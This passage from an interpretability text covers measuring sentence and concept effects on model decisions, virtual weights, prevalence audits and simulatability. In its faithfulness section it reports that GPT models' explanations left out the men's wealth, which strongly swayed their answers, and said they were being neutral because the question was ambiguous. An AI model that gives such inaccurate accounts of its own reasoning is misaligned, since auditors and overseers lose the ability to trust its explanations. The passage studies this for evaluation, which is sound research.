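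$$\mathrm{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\bigl[p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\bigr].$$

A single resample gives a yes or no, so the estimate for one sentence is nearly useless, but the average over a cluster can be useful. If a cluster has 2,000 sentences and the model is equally likely to produce a yes or a no for each, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

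The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had the clearest effect, raising the chance of a yes by about 2 to 7.5 percentage points on five of the résumés. Macar and colleagues suggest that it works by restating that the decision is only about an interview. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of a yes by 5.9 points. A sentence's effect can differ from its correlation with the answer. The answer is no 99% of the time when "Therefore, the answer is no" appears, but that sentence has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer.

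Other effects changed sign between résumés. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points on one, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points on three others. Effects this small could be noise, but they could also be real, since a sentence's effect depends on what the model would otherwise have written. If they are real, an average over all the résumés would hide them.

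The researchers also compared the traces for Black female and White male names. Sentences that encouraged an interview tended to appear more often for the Black female names, but the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression with 16 sentence clusters per résumé, the presence or absence of the clusters accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This regression didn't use resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation. For example, a cluster of sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" could account for most of the difference without explaining why the decisions differed.

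### Shared concepts and partial pooling

An analyst can also compare prompts by named concepts instead of token positions. "Smokes 20 a day" and "gave up cigarettes in 2019" share no words, but both give a value for the concept of smoking history. The analyst can change that value in each patient's notes, measure the effect on the model's answer, and combine the effects across patients.

Partial pooling estimates both levels together, as a compromise between noisy results for single patients and an average that hides their differences. If $\bar{y}_j$ is the effect measured in case $j$ from $n$ answers and $\mu$ is the average effect over all cases, the estimate for case $j$ is

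$$\hat\theta_j = w\,\bar{y}_j + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between cases and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single measurement. Suppose smoking history raises the chance of a scan by 0.10 on average, with $\tau = 0.10$, and one patient has a measured effect of 0.40. If the model is about evenly split between scan and no scan, comparing one answer generated with the history to one generated without it gives $\sigma^2 = 0.5$.

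| Answers per version of the notes | Weight $w$ | Estimate for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The analyst estimates $\tau$ from the data, so the method also measures heterogeneity. If $\tau$ is zero, every case is assigned the average effect. However, the method makes a truly exceptional patient look more ordinary than they are. Pulling estimates towards the average also works poorly if the effect is strongly positive in half of the cases and strongly negative in the rest.

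Matton and colleagues avoid the second problem by pooling the size of effects but not their direction. They assign each concept to a category and assume the effects in a category are centered on zero, with a standard deviation estimated from the data. In the simplified formula, this means setting $\mu$ to zero and giving each category its own $\tau$. With 50 answers per version, a measured effect of 0.40 becomes 0.36 if $\tau$ is 0.3 and 0.08 if $\tau$ is 0.05. Their actual model does this for the log-odds of each answer.

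They used the method to test whether models' explanations mention what really influenced them. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question to change or remove one at a time. The effect of a concept $C$ with value $c$ in question $x$ is the average change in the distribution of answers $Y$ over a set $V$ of alternative values:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, p(Y \mid x)\bigr).$$

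A model's faithfulness on one question is the correlation between these effects and how often its explanations cite each concept. Its dataset-level faithfulness is the average over questions. The study used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent.

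| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, which had by far the largest effect, and their faithfulness score was −0.34. The plain correlation of the model's figures in the table is −0.50, so pooling moved the score towards the model's average of 0.56. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations also left out the influence of wealth, so a good score doesn't rule out a serious omission. The size of an effect doesn't show which way the answers changed, so the researchers also looked at the answers. Both models nearly always answered "Undetermined" to the original question, but they often chose the man who had asked for help when the men's wealth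 was missing. Their explanations said they hadn't chosen because the question was ambiguous.

Similar omissions recurred across the dataset. Both GPT models consistently cited behaviour and left out social identity, regardless of how much each affected their answers. The average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the 90% intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Scores on the medical questions were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50.

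The method depends on how the auxiliary model divides up the concepts. In one question it listed both the people's genders and their "social identities", which included gender, so neither could change alone. The researchers also merged 40 categories into three for the stereotype questions, so that each would contain enough concepts. If race has large effects and age has none, a shared "identity" category shrinks the estimated effects of race too much and those of age too little. All the questions were multiple-choice, and with free-text answers the analyst would also have to code the outputs.

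### Connections that hold for every prompt

A more ambitious approach is to read general rules directly from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, who built attribution graphs for single prompts, also tried this with the features of their cross-layer transcoder. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Bigr\rangle.$$

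The sum covers everything $s$ writes between the two features' layers, and the product measures how much of it $t$ reads. Multiplying $V_{st}$ by the activation of $s$ gives the direct influence of $s$ on $t$ in any prompt, excluding influence through attention.

The main obstacle is interference. A model has far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. For instance, three equally spaced directions in two dimensions have a cosine of −0.5 with one another, so features that use them appear to suppress each other even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to unrelated features.

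They tried two remedies. One was to study a narrow domain. On 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. The other was to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

If the features are never active together, the result is zero. But this method can make a tiny virtual weight look important, and it handles suppression badly, because a feature that switches another off is rarely active at the same time. The result also depends on a dataset again, because someone has to choose which texts to average the activations over.

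In the preliminary note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to general circuit analysis, and write that Anthropic's team studied single prompts largely to avoid it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear examples of interference in a trained one-layer model. In one, the strongest virtual weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

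Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of virtual weights that least affected the output while increasing loss by only 0.01. But the model had about 331 million virtual weights, so roughly 100 million remained. Even the most helpful 2.4%, which they estimate account for 90% of the total benefit, would be about 8 million weights, more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. They conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers probably need a better set of features.

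An alternative is to train models in which most weights are zero from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each weight in such a model does without first choosing a behaviour to explain. Its findings apply to models trained this way, so they don't explain an ordinary model already in use.

### From case studies to prevalence

While weights remain hard to read, researchers can still make general claims by applying a case-study method to a random sample. Suppose the auditor draws 60 of last year's scan recommendations at random and finds that the patient's age was part of the mechanism in 15 of them. The estimated prevalence is 25%. With $\hat{p} = 0.25$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson 95% interval is

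$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

or about 16% to 37%. If the auditor finds the mechanism in none of the 60 cases, it could still occur in about 5% of the population, because a random sample of 60 would miss a mechanism that common about 5% of the time.

The interval applies only to the population sampled, here one model's scan recommendations at one hospital last year. If the auditor deliberately oversamples one kind of case, they must also weight each kind by its share of that population. Suppose age matters in 15 of 30 recommendations that drew complaints and in 3 of 30 that didn't. The combined share is 30%, but if only 2% of all recommendations draw complaints, the estimated prevalence is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 10%, or about 11%.

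Cases that the method fails to explain also make the estimate less certain. Suppose that 15 of the 60 attribution graphs show the mechanism, 20 clearly lack it and 25 are unreadable. The mechanism could then be present in anywhere from 25% to 67% of the sample. Dropping the unreadable graphs gives 43%, which is correct only if the mechanism is equally common in readable and unreadable cases.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

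An explanation that generalizes should help people predict what the model will do on inputs they haven't seen. Researchers call this property simulatability, and they can test it without classes as long as they have a way to compare the predicted answer with the real one.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test to compare feature attributions with explanations that models write themselves. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The attributions came from MExGen, and a fixed template turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs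 of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and tokens | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The format mattered a lot. Adding the most important tokens to the top sentence reduced its benefit, and wording the attributions more fluently helped very little. Explanations could also mislead. In one case, GPT-5-mini predicted the right name without an explanation, but after reading the chain of thought it wrongly predicted that the model would give no answer.

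Much of the large gain from chains of thought came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model, so the gain doesn't show that the chains reveal how a particular model works. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In a second test, they trained a smaller model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations. Chains of thought were the only explanations that consistently helped, and the gains from template attributions agreed poorly with those in the first test. Both tests used short answers, so the results may not carry over to longer text.

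Each of these explanations concerned a single answer, but an auditor could test a dataset-level claim in the same way. Suppose the claim is that the hospital's model recommends a scan for a cough unless the patient was scanned recently. The auditor could ask people to predict the model's recommendations for new notes, giving some people the claim, some a false claim of similar length and some no claim. The people given the real claim should predict most accurately.

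An explanation can improve people's overall accuracy at guessing a model's output but help little when the model is wrong, so the model's mistakes are worth scoring separately. In Yin and Neubig's study of human guesses, people with gradient-based contrastive explanations chose GPT-2's word 79% of the time when GPT-2 was right but only 52% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.
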